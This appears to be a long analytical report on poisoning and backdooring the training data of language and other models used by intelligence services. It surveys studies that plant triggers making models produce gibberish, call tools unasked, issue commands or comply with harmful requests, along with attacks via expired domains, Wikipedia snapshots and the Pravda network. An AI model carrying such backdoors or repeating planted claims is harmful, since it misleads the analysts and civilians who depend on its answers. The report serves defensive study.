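| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| *SilentCall* | Using a tool unasked | Fine-tuning | None succeeded below 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | Issuing an exact command | From scratch, then clean training | 250 failed, 2,500 gave at most 1.4% success |

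The documents also differed in length. In Hu and colleagues' study, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, so each averaged 200 tokens. Their 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250. Length cannot fully explain the different results, because 2,500 of the short documents contained slightly more text than the 250 long ones and still had very little effect.

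The later training also complicates the comparison. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues focused on the finished agent. The file-path backdoor became much stronger during the clean training in between, rising from 30.2% to 92.0% after the first stage in the 4-billion-parameter model. Before that stage, the model had not learned the conversation format in which it was supposed to issue commands.

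Hu and colleagues' results do not show whether the number of documents required for a command is constant. They put 50,000 documents into each of three datasets, of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, and used a larger model for each. With the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and success neither stayed constant like the number of documents nor fell steadily with their share of the dataset.

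Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), an altered model wrote lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name, and an unaltered model wrote lists for other prompts. A third model, trained on 5,000 of the altered model's lists, never answered in German when the name appeared in ordinary conversation. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from the unaltered model, it answered in German 72% of the time. The clean examples may have helped the model link the hidden difference between the two sets of lists to the name. A target would struggle to copy this, since the poisoned examples have to come from a specially altered model, but the experiment shows that a service cannot assume more clean data will help.

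### What theory adds

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) partly explain how such a small share of the data can be enough. In their mathematical model, an attacker takes a fraction π of the examples in one category, adds a trigger of strength α to each, and relabels them as the other category. They ask how strong the trigger must be as π shrinks.

A network with fixed internal features can detect only the shift that poisoned examples cause in an average. The attack's success then depends on π × α², where π is the poisoned share of the training data and α is the strength of the trigger. An attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong. A network that learns its own features can develop one that responds to the trigger itself. Success then depends on π × α⁴, and the same cut requires a trigger only 3.2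 times as strong, because 3.2⁴ is about 100.

The poisoned share fell by a factor of nearly 22 between the smallest and largest models in the gibberish experiment. By these rules, the trigger would have had to become 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 2.2 times as strong with learned ones, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen it. The theory comes closer to their result when it includes feature learning, but it does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. Seddik and Seddik claim only that it is consistent with one.

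The calculation's conditions are also far from those of a language model. It covers a single artificial neuron that sorts bell-curve data into two categories, with the learned feature already pointing in the ideal direction. It assumes unlimited data, so poison can be measured only as a share of the data, not as a number of examples. A phrase in a document also has no obvious equivalent of the trigger's "strength". The theory still helps interpret Hu and colleagues' results, because in it the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the trigger. Their two triggers had very different success rates at the same contamination rate of 0.1%.

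The theory also predicts that accuracy on clean examples changes in proportion to π², the square of the poisoned share. Halving the poisoned share would cut the change to a quarter, so smaller attacks quickly become harder to detect from ordinary test scores.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied that loss of general quality in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. When they corrupted a share ε of the training data, the model's perplexity on clean text rose by an amount roughly proportional to ε^a. A smooth mathematical model gives a = 2, but their training runs gave exponents that were not whole numbers. They can explain such exponents if rare, extreme examples carry much of what a language model learns.

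In Halder and colleagues' solvable model, the exponent a also depends on the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. It is q ÷ (q + 2) if the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, and 2 − 2 ÷ q if there are far more examples than parameters, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. With q = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so their theory cannot explain why 250 documents worked in one study and failed in another. It does suggest that a service could not apply the relation between contamination and lost quality in one training run to another with a different ratio of data to parameters.

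### English, Chinese and mixed-language collections

A captured archive may contain several languages, and a backdoor planted in one may also work in the others. Researchers in an earlier study reported that when they poisoned the training data of BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o in one or two languages, the backdoor spread to more than ten others, generally with success rates above 90%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried a similar attack on three smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 6,000 examples, split equally among English, Chinese and French, and poisoned a tenth of either the English or the Chinese examples to make the models mention a certain brand. They wrote the poisoned text in two different ways and tested each model in the two languages they had not poisoned. The attack's success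 rate was zero in all 24 tests.

The English half of this result is weak evidence, because the attack barely worked in English. Li and colleagues report English success rates of 0.7% and 1.0% for one model, so there was almost no effect to transfer. Chinese poisoning worked much better in Chinese, so its failure to spread is stronger evidence. They suggest that a model must be good at connecting languages before a backdoor can cross between them, which would explain why the larger models behaved differently.

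If a service trains a small model on a mix of Arabic, Pashto and English documents, a backdoor planted in the Arabic or Pashto text might affect only that language. English-only tests would then miss it. A more capable model might carry the backdoor into English, where those tests would be more likely to find it, but where it could also affect more users. Neither study covered spoken dialects, or names that people spell differently in each script. If the service translates the whole archive into English before training, differences between the original languages can no longer contain the backdoor.

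### An archive the size of bin Laden's

American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011 and took his computers and storage devices. In November 2017 the CIA published nearly 470,000 files from the raid, about 18,000 of them documents. Much of the rest was audio, images and video, including films and cartoons that al-Qaeda had not made.

If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain 18 million tokens. Even the smallest model in the gibberish experiment was normally trained on 12 billion, so a service would have to mix such an archive into a much larger collection or use it to train an existing model further.

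If an adversary added 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, they would make up 2.3% of the archive's text and about one in 73 of its documents. The model might learn from them equally well in a collection thousands of times larger, but people would be much more likely to notice them in the archive. This is because analysts read captured documents for their intelligence value, while nobody could read a collection of 100 billion words.

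A service with a small archive may also train on it several times. Souly and colleagues did not test whether five passes over 50 poisoned documents would have the same effect as one pass over 250, so a service that repeats its archive cannot assume that 100 poisoned documents are too few to do harm.

To poison a model deliberately through captured documents, the target must expect both the capture and the training. Bin Laden could hardly have planned for a language model in 2011, so the Abbottabad files are unlikely to have been written to poison one, though they may contain boasts and lies meant for human readers. A group storing files today could plan for such training, but its own members need those files, and false documents could mislead them. The group also gets only one attempt, because it cannot add to the archive after the raid or see how the intelligence service uses it. To activate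 a backdoor later, it would need the service to collect new messages or another device containing the trigger.

Ordinary data preparation may remove the poison before training. If a target had saved one letter 250 times, removing duplicates would leave a single copy. Souly et al. and Hu et al. both varied their documents and put them straight into the training data, so their results don't show what would survive such cleaning. A filter for unreadable text would probably catch gibberish, but plain statements written as technical notes would be harder to find. Training on only part of the archive reduces the number further. If a target planted 1,000 varied documents and the service chose a tenth of the archive at random, about 100 would remain, which was too few to make a model produce gibberish in tests.

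Later training is a less dependable protection. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, then trained them on 50 examples of refusing such requests. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one model but rose from 82% to 88% in another. A service loses even this protection if it adds a captured archive last, to give a finished model specialist knowledge, because no clean training follows.

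### Planted behaviours and false beliefs

A target might prefer to plant a false belief instead of a backdoor, so that the model answers wrongly whenever an analyst asks about, say, where a courier lives. This would not require a trigger. There is less evidence that documents can plant such beliefs than that they can plant behaviours.

Hu and colleagues come closest. They modelled their plain statements on an earlier technique that gives a model false knowledge by training it on documents that present falsehoods as fact. They think the statements worked better than the demonstrations because the model learned a rule it could apply in new situations, rather than a habit of responding that clean conversations could overwrite. But they measured only whether the agent issued the command, not whether it would describe the rule as true. The statements and demonstrations also differed in format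 and variety, so belief is one of several possible explanations.

Other experiments changed a model's attitude towards a subject. According to Souly and colleagues, an earlier study used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Li and colleagues tried to make three models negative about one politician by poisoning 1% of 52,000 examples. Instead, about 70% of the models' answers about him became positive, compared with at most 0.5% of their answers on similar subjects. The researchers suspect that the poisoned text, which another model had written, did not have the intended tone.

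Unlike a rare trigger, a false belief also has to compete with other evidence. Suppose 12 documents in an archive mention the courier's home. Eight planted ones name one town, and four genuine ones name another. A model that matched these frequencies would give the false town a probability of 67%. Adding 10 billion words of unrelated news would not change that figure, and neither would training the model to be polite and follow instructions, because neither mentions the courier. Adding 20 accurate reports from sources outside the group would reduce it to 8 ÷ 32, or 25%.

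## Planted web content and open-source intelligence models

A group that wants an intelligence service to believe its courier lives in a certain town can publish the claim rather than wait for a raid on its archive. Open-source intelligence draws on public material such as news sites, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Anybody can add to the open web, so a false page may come from a surveillance target, a foreign government or someone the service has never heard of.

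### From a web page to an analyst's answer

A public web page can reach an intelligence service's model by three routes. A technology company may copy the page into the training data of a commercial model that the service later adopts. The service may collect the page and fine-tune a model on it. Or, through retrieval, software may find the page when an analyst asks a question and pass its text to the model.

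| Route | Who selects the page | When a new page can affect answers | How the service can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model's training data | The company | When the service adopts a newer version | Change models, or train against the error |
| The service's own fine-tuning | The service | After the next retraining | Delete the page and retrain |
| Retrieval | Search software | As soon as the software can find it | Block the page |

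Retrieval does not change the model, so only the first two routes involve data poisoning as defined here. Hershkovitz uses a wider definition that includes tampering with the sources a model retrieves.

The service knows least about the commercial model, because it did not choose the training data and may never see it.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider with little money could do so.

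They began with ten picture datasets. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, these datasets list web links to pictures, each with a caption or a person's name, instead of storing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on them must download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls which pictures its links deliver but cannot change the captions. The effect resembles label flipping, because the original caption no longer matches the picture.

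In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the pictures in each of the ten datasets had addresses on expired domains. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in any one dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million listed in LAION-400M.

An attacker could do damage with far fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. They made the model misclassify a chosen picture as they wanted in 60% of attempts, and made a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90%.

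The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested images from them. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In the dataset they could check most thoroughly, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

Their other attack concerned Wikipedia, which supplies text for many language models. Volunteers often remove malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and an edit that gets into a copy stays there after volunteers correct the live page. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying software would reach a given article. They combined this with records of how long past edits had survived, and estimated that an attacker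 could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Datasets in several languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so a service that needs a model of a less common language may have to train it on a Wikipedia that is easier to poison and makes up more of the data.

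### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed countering the threat from the expired domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. Software can then reject any download whose hash does not match the published one.

By the time the researchers revised their paper in 2024, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

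The check also rejects many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often because websites had resized or compressed them. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the pictures still online. An intelligence service can avoid this problem by saving a copy of each page or picture when it first collects it, instead of just a link.

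For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit. They also suggested holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. This would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikipedia's operators acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it.

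None of these remedies detects a page that was false from the start. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages used to train language models, has no trusted originals to compare its pages against and no editor who checks each page. Carlini and colleagues consider trusting only information that appears on many different websites, but an attacker could set up many websites.

### The Pravda network

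The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, has done something similar on a very large scale. It translates and reposts material from Russian state media and other friendly sources. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network has 150 domains. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, or almost 10,000 a day. The group thinks the true number is higher because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

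Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. According to the German broadcaster DW, some of their pages get about 1,000 visitors a month, while the Russian state channel RT's website gets more than 14.4 million visits. The Pravda sites have no search function, and many don't scroll properly. Researchers therefore suspect that the network's real audience is software. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models.

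The claim that the network was built to influence AI models is an inference from how the sites look and how much they publish. The most direct statement of such a plan comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but it doesn't establish why the operators built the network. Kremlin campaigns also exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a count of millions of articles would help them do that even if no model ever learned from the articles.

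### Two audits of chatbots

The network became widely known in March 2025 through an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. AIN.UA's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the ten as ChatGPT-4o, You.com's Smart Assistant, Grok, Pi, Le Chat, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

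NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a later academic audit, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

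They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of counting some answers as repeating a claim when those answers had flagged the claim as disinformation. Without the classification rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can tell how much this raised its figure. The two rates also come from different sets of chatbots and questions, so the lower one does not show that chatbots had improved in the meantime.

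The number of citations depended heavily on the question.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims modelled on Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. A chatbot that searches for a very specific claim may find only the site that invented it. They argue that if the network had successfully shaped the models, Pravda citations should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

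### Learned in training or found in a search

Comparing broad and narrow questions doesn't show whether a chatbot learned Pravda's claims in training or found them in a search. Thousands of articles debunk the broad claims, so even a model trained on Pravda's version would probably answer those questions correctly. The narrow claims would appear in a chatbot's answers in either case.

The citations are better evidence of retrieval. All four chatbots could search the web, and every prompt asked for links to sources. A model answering without a search often invents web addresses, but the researchers saw no invented ones. Two of the Pravda stories behind the narrow questions were only about five and ten weeks old when the chatbots were tested. Companies usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so the chatbots probably found those stories by searching, although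 similar rumours had circulated earlier.

However, retrieved Pravda pages explain few of the 21 false answers. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. Gemini gave 14 of the answers and never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from other websites, training or fabrication by the model, and the experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. Asking the same models the same questions with web search switched off would test more directly what they had learned in training.

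Press coverage often left out this uncertainty. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, though they also mentioned its effect on web crawlers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the audit as a finding about training.

Evidence about training data came later, in April 2026, when DFRLab reported finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, an archive from which developers take training text, along with further signs that language models had absorbed it. A particular developer may still have removed the content, especially because the network republishes other people's articles and developers commonly delete duplicates. The network has published far more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model write gibberish, but those experiments did not measure whether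 a model would treat a false claim as true.

The network can also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. A model trained on such an article learns the contributor's sentence, which may repeat the false claim in better prose and without the suspicious domain name. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and models may then rely on the same corrupted source. An analyst who checks a model's answer against Wikipedia would see agreement and could mistake it for independent confirmation.

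Data voids also matter more to an intelligence service than to the general public. Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users are unlikely to encounter Pravda's claims, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects. Intelligence analysts, however, ask such questions every day. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (NewsGuard, 2025) describes Russia, China and Iran as exploiting these gaps.

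### Government systems that use public data

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, it searches information from satellites, data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors. The Brennan Center also says the system includes Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon has since moved most of its classified work to other companies' models.

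Civilian agencies use similar tools. *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's latest AI inventory lists more than 200 uses of AI, including the immigration agency ICE's tools for reviewing social media and mobile phone data.

These descriptions cover the data that officials search or analyse, which may differ from the data used to train the models. The route into training through commercial models is better documented. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, and that companies train such models partly on public information. There is less public evidence that agencies fine-tune their own models on posts they have collected.

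There is also no public evidence that planted web content has corrupted one of these systems. A July opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem. The article also credits DFRLab and Britain's AI Security Institute with finding adversarial content in the training data of widely used models. If this refers to the institute's part in the 250-document study, it is a misreading, because the researchers poisoned their own models.

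### Harm to civilians and the risk of escalation

Anyone can read a false page on the open web, not only its intended target. *The Data Is the Target*, a 2026 essay from Homeland Security News Wire, argues that a military trying to fool an opponent's targeting system could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. The essay's reasoning is that military AI systems generally become more useful with more data, so their owners combine secret intelligence with commercial and public information. An attack on the commercial or public data then affects everyone else who relies on it. For example, false ship positions planted to mislead a navy could also mislead port operators and insurers.

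The essay describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and open-source data. The essay uses the case to illustrate the danger of combining sources. It doesn't attribute the error to poisoning, but a planted record could cause the same kind of mistake.

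After such a mistake, a government would have to decide whether its system had failed or an enemy had misled it. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for Britain's Foreign Office, examined five scenarios and found that this ambiguity can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Non-state groups make it even harder to identify who was responsible. The study recommends investigating serious incidents, preparing fallback systems and agreeing on ways to communicate with adversaries.

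The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is more sceptical that AI itself raises the risk of escalation. It expects governments to respond mainly to physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved, although it agrees that speed and opacity leave more room for human error. On this view, if poisoned data caused a navy to board the wrong ship, the danger would come from the boarding, and a corrupted chatbot answer that nobody acted on would be unlikely to start a crisis.

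Legal limits on data poisoning are weak before a war begins. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* points out that the law of armed conflict applies once there is a conflict and rarely covers data poisoned in peacetime. Human rights law may restrict some poisoning that foreseeably affects civilian systems, but it is harder to apply across borders or when nobody can prove who was responsible.

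Another Lieber Institute article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, considers how the United States might poison its adversaries' military AI. It warns that adversaries could use the same techniques against American models. If the United States planted poison on public websites, American companies' crawlers could also copy it into the training data of models that the Pentagon later adopts. The officials who planted it would then have to reveal a secret operation to get it removed.

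## What a surveillance target can know about collection and retraining

A surveillance target cannot question an intelligence service's model and may not know that it exists, whereas someone who plants a false claim on the web can look for the page in a search engine and ask a public chatbot about it. Sceptics argue that this makes deliberate poisoning impractical. They say the target would have to know that the service collects a particular channel and keeps the content for training, how it labels that content, when it retrains the model, and whether the model learned what he intended.

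*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. According to the paper, researchers often assume, without much justification, that an attacker can get material into the training data. The developers of the Llama models, for example, filter their web text heavily and supervise the writing of their later training data. An attacker also loses control of his examples once he releases them, and later training that he knows nothing about may overwrite their effect.

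Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker", particularly about how much training data an attacker can alter. But they found that the assumptions behind all six kinds of attack they examined, including poisoning and backdoors, are relevant in practice.

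### Testing the five premises

The first premise is the weakest, because the target can act on a guess. If he wrongly suspects a phone tap, he loses only the few minutes he spent on a misleading message. The objection about access from He et al. doesn't apply either, since the intelligence service collects its data from the target. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes earlier attacks as limited mainly by the need to get into curated datasets, and reports that poisoning also works on uncurated ones. An archive of raw intercepts is closer to an uncurated dataset.

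A surveillance target can't directly see whether an intelligence service trains models on what it collects, but he may learn this from a single press report. He also doesn't need the training to happen soon, because a service may keep material for years, as the French bill of 2021 allowed.

A target can sometimes predict a label without controlling it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested this by altering Android apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal had considered the originals of 11,847 altered apps harmless, and 89% of the altered versions kept that label. A target can be at least as confident that an analyst will label his small talk as routine. But he will be wrong if the intelligence service labels messages by phone number or by later arrests.

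The retraining date matters much more to a target who wants to hide a particular operation than to one who wants a lasting backdoor or a generally worse model.

The target has no good way to tell whether the poisoning worked, so he would be foolish to stake an operation on it. But the model may be damaged whether or not he knows, and accidental mislabelling requires no knowledge at all. His uncertainty is therefore a better reason to expect few deliberate attempts than to trust a particular model.

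### How much knowledge the published attacks need

Experiments differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) assumes that he knows the model's current parameters and the rule for updating them. At an intelligence service, only an insider or a very successful spy would have that information. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes that he knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

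Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model or its training data. They added about 50 poisoned pictures to some 600,000 used to train a face recogniser. The backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time when a picture contained its trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses. However, the attacker also chose the labels on the poisoned pictures, and the researchers suggest that an insider on the data collection team could add the pictures.

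*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) also holds that backdoors require "virtually no knowledge about the target model". Hu and colleagues planted their command without knowing the model's design or later training, though they assumed that their documents would reach the training data. A target trying to plant a backdoor is therefore hindered less by not knowing the model than by not knowing what material the service selects and how it labels that material.

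Suciu and colleagues measured the effect of partial knowledge. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker by four things:

- **Features:** which properties of each example he knows the model uses.
- **Algorithm:** what he knows about the training method.
- **Instances:** which training examples he has.
- **Leverage:** which features he can change.

A surveillance target can change his words and the times of his calls, for example, but not what a neighbour reports about him.

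One poisoning attack uses correctly labelled examples to make a classifier misjudge a single chosen item. The attacker trains his own copy of the classifier from whatever he knows and tries the poison on it first. The table shows results from tests on a malware detector, with 1,717 attempts in each row.

| Attacker's limitation | Success on his own copy | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
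| None | 50% | 50% |
| Does not know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has only a tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| Knows only 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows only 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding the detector's features from the attacker protected it far better than hiding its algorithm's settings. It also made the attacker overconfident, because his copy was easier to fool than the real detector. A surveillance target who tested poison on his own model could make the same mistake and rely on a backdoor that the real model did not have.

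Limiting the attacker's knowledge did little to protect a neural network that classified pictures. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 62% to 71% of the time under the various limits. A service therefore cannot assume that secrecy will protect a neural network as well as it protected the malware detector, which used a simpler linear method.

Even an attacker who knows everything about a model can fail if he can change only some of its inputs. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could write posts but not change the databases, and succeeded only 6% of the time. An intelligence service can limit a target's influence over its model in the same way, by combining his messages with information he does not produce.

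*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are infeasible, partly because they require so much knowledge. RAND, which published the study, notes that combining different sensors reduces the risk further.

There is still little evidence of this kind. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (September 2026) leaves partial attacker knowledge to future work.

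### Where a target could learn more

Leaks can reveal a great deal, but the information is often old. The SKYNET slides, which described some of the model's features, were three years old when The Intercept published them, and the NSA could have changed the model by then.

Former insiders may reveal what a service collects without mentioning models. In 2014, +972 Magazine reported that 43 members of Unit 8200 had refused to serve and publicly accused it of using private information to blackmail Palestinians. In a later investigation, the magazine reported that soldiers from the unit had also testified to monitoring civilians with no connection to militant groups, looking for financial trouble, illness or details of their sexual orientation. A Palestinian who read this would learn that the unit might be listening to him even if he had done nothing wrong. The 2024 lecture on the unit's language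 model did confirm the training, but the published account of it doesn't mention labels or retraining dates.

A serving insider could answer all five questions. He might also be able to change the labels himself, in which case nobody would need to poison the intercepts.

Procurement notices and contracts can identify a supplier, a purpose and a start date. They may show which commercial model an intelligence service is adapting, but they are unlikely to describe the secret training data. Court records reveal more about collection. If a prosecutor quotes a text message, the defendant knows that the state obtained it, though perhaps from a seized phone rather than an intercept. But governments can keep such details out of court, as the United States did by invoking state secrets in the Kareem case.

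MI5 learned what the Germans believed from decrypted messages. The nearest equivalent most surveillance targets have is visible consequences, such as arrests. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that language models, used alongside mass surveillance, had significantly increased the frequency of arrests in the West Bank. People there could notice the increase but could not tell which messages or models had caused it.

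A fall in arrests would be just as hard to interpret. If a group loses an average of two members a month to unrelated arrests, it will lose one or none in about 40% of months by chance. The service may also leave a suspect alone because it wants to keep listening to him or because an analyst has dismissed an alert.

A target's ability to learn about collection and retraining, and to use what he learns, depends on who he is. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method for rating attacks on a particular AI system. The system's owner completes the method's questionnaire separately for each kind of attacker, such as an employee or an outsider, because their access and skills differ. A foreign intelligence service can recruit insiders, steal documents, collect similar traffic to build a realistic copy of the model, and wait years for a result. A group of a dozen people can do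 little of this, but it has its own messages, which may be most of the training examples for a model built to recognise that group. In the FAIL framework's terms, the group may know many of the instances but few of the features.

### The odds for one message and for a thousand

Uncertainty about collection and retraining affects all of a target's messages together, while uncertainty about selection can affect each one separately. The difference matters when estimating the risk. In this example, with invented figures, there is an 80% chance that the service collects the channel and a 50% chance that it retrains in time to affect the target's operation. It selects 10% of collected messages for training, and 50% of those receive the label he needs. One planted message has a chance of

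0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%

of becoming a useful training example in time. If he plants 1,000 messages, the average is 20 useful examples. The chance of reaching a particular number depends on which steps the messages share.

| Steps with the same outcome for every message | Chance of at least 10 useful examples | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 99% | 2% |
| Collection and retraining | 40% | 40% |
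| Collection, retraining and labelling | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, each message passes or fails each step independently, so the total stays close to 20. In reality, the service either collects the channel or does not, so the second row gives him a 60% chance of no useful examples and a 40% chance of about 50. In the third row, the service also gives all the messages the same label, so he gets about 100 useful examples or none.

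A service that treated the steps as independent and multiplied their probabilities would overestimate the danger if ten examples were enough to cause harm. If 30 were needed, it would estimate the risk at 2% when the true figure was 20% or 40%.

The target could not raise the 40% in the second row by sending more messages, but it would rise to 50% if a leak confirmed that the service collected the channel, or to 80% if he instead learned that the service would retrain in time. Even then, the model might not learn what he wanted it to.

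### Poison that its author cannot revise

A poisoner's position can also weaken over time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. These tools slightly alter photographs before people post them online, and a face recogniser trained on the altered pictures is supposed to fail on ordinary pictures of the same person. Here the poisoners are people protecting their privacy, and the defender is a company that copies their photographs.

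The researchers point out that the user cannot change a picture once the company has copied it, while the company can try new training methods on it for years. Any alteration the user made beforehand must therefore defeat every future model. The user also cannot tell whether the alteration has worked, because he has no access to the company's model.

They tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, with 20 celebrities taking turns as the user. An ordinary recogniser misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people who had altered all their training pictures 55% to 77% of the time. The researchers then ran the alteration tools on other people's pictures and trained the recogniser to treat the altered and original versions alike. Altering pictures then gave users no advantage. A separate detector found 99.8% of altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged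 were altered.

A company could also wait for a better recogniser. Fawkes, released in July 2020, did not work against a recogniser published in March 2021. Users could not protect their old pictures by switching to a newer version of the tool. The new version fooled one recogniser every time when it had altered all of a user's pictures, but only 6% of the time when half of them had the old alterations instead.

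The experiments used tidy datasets and one attacker at a time, but the argument about timing does not depend on those conditions. It also applies to a surveillance target, because he cannot withdraw an intercepted message and the service can re-examine it later with newer tools.

That later examination is useless if the service has already acted. If a poisoned model causes a service to overlook a planned attack, finding the poison after the attack won't prevent it. Garbo's message about a second landing would still have served its purpose if the Germans had recognised it as false in August. Deletion rules can also remove the messages before anyone has better tools to examine them.

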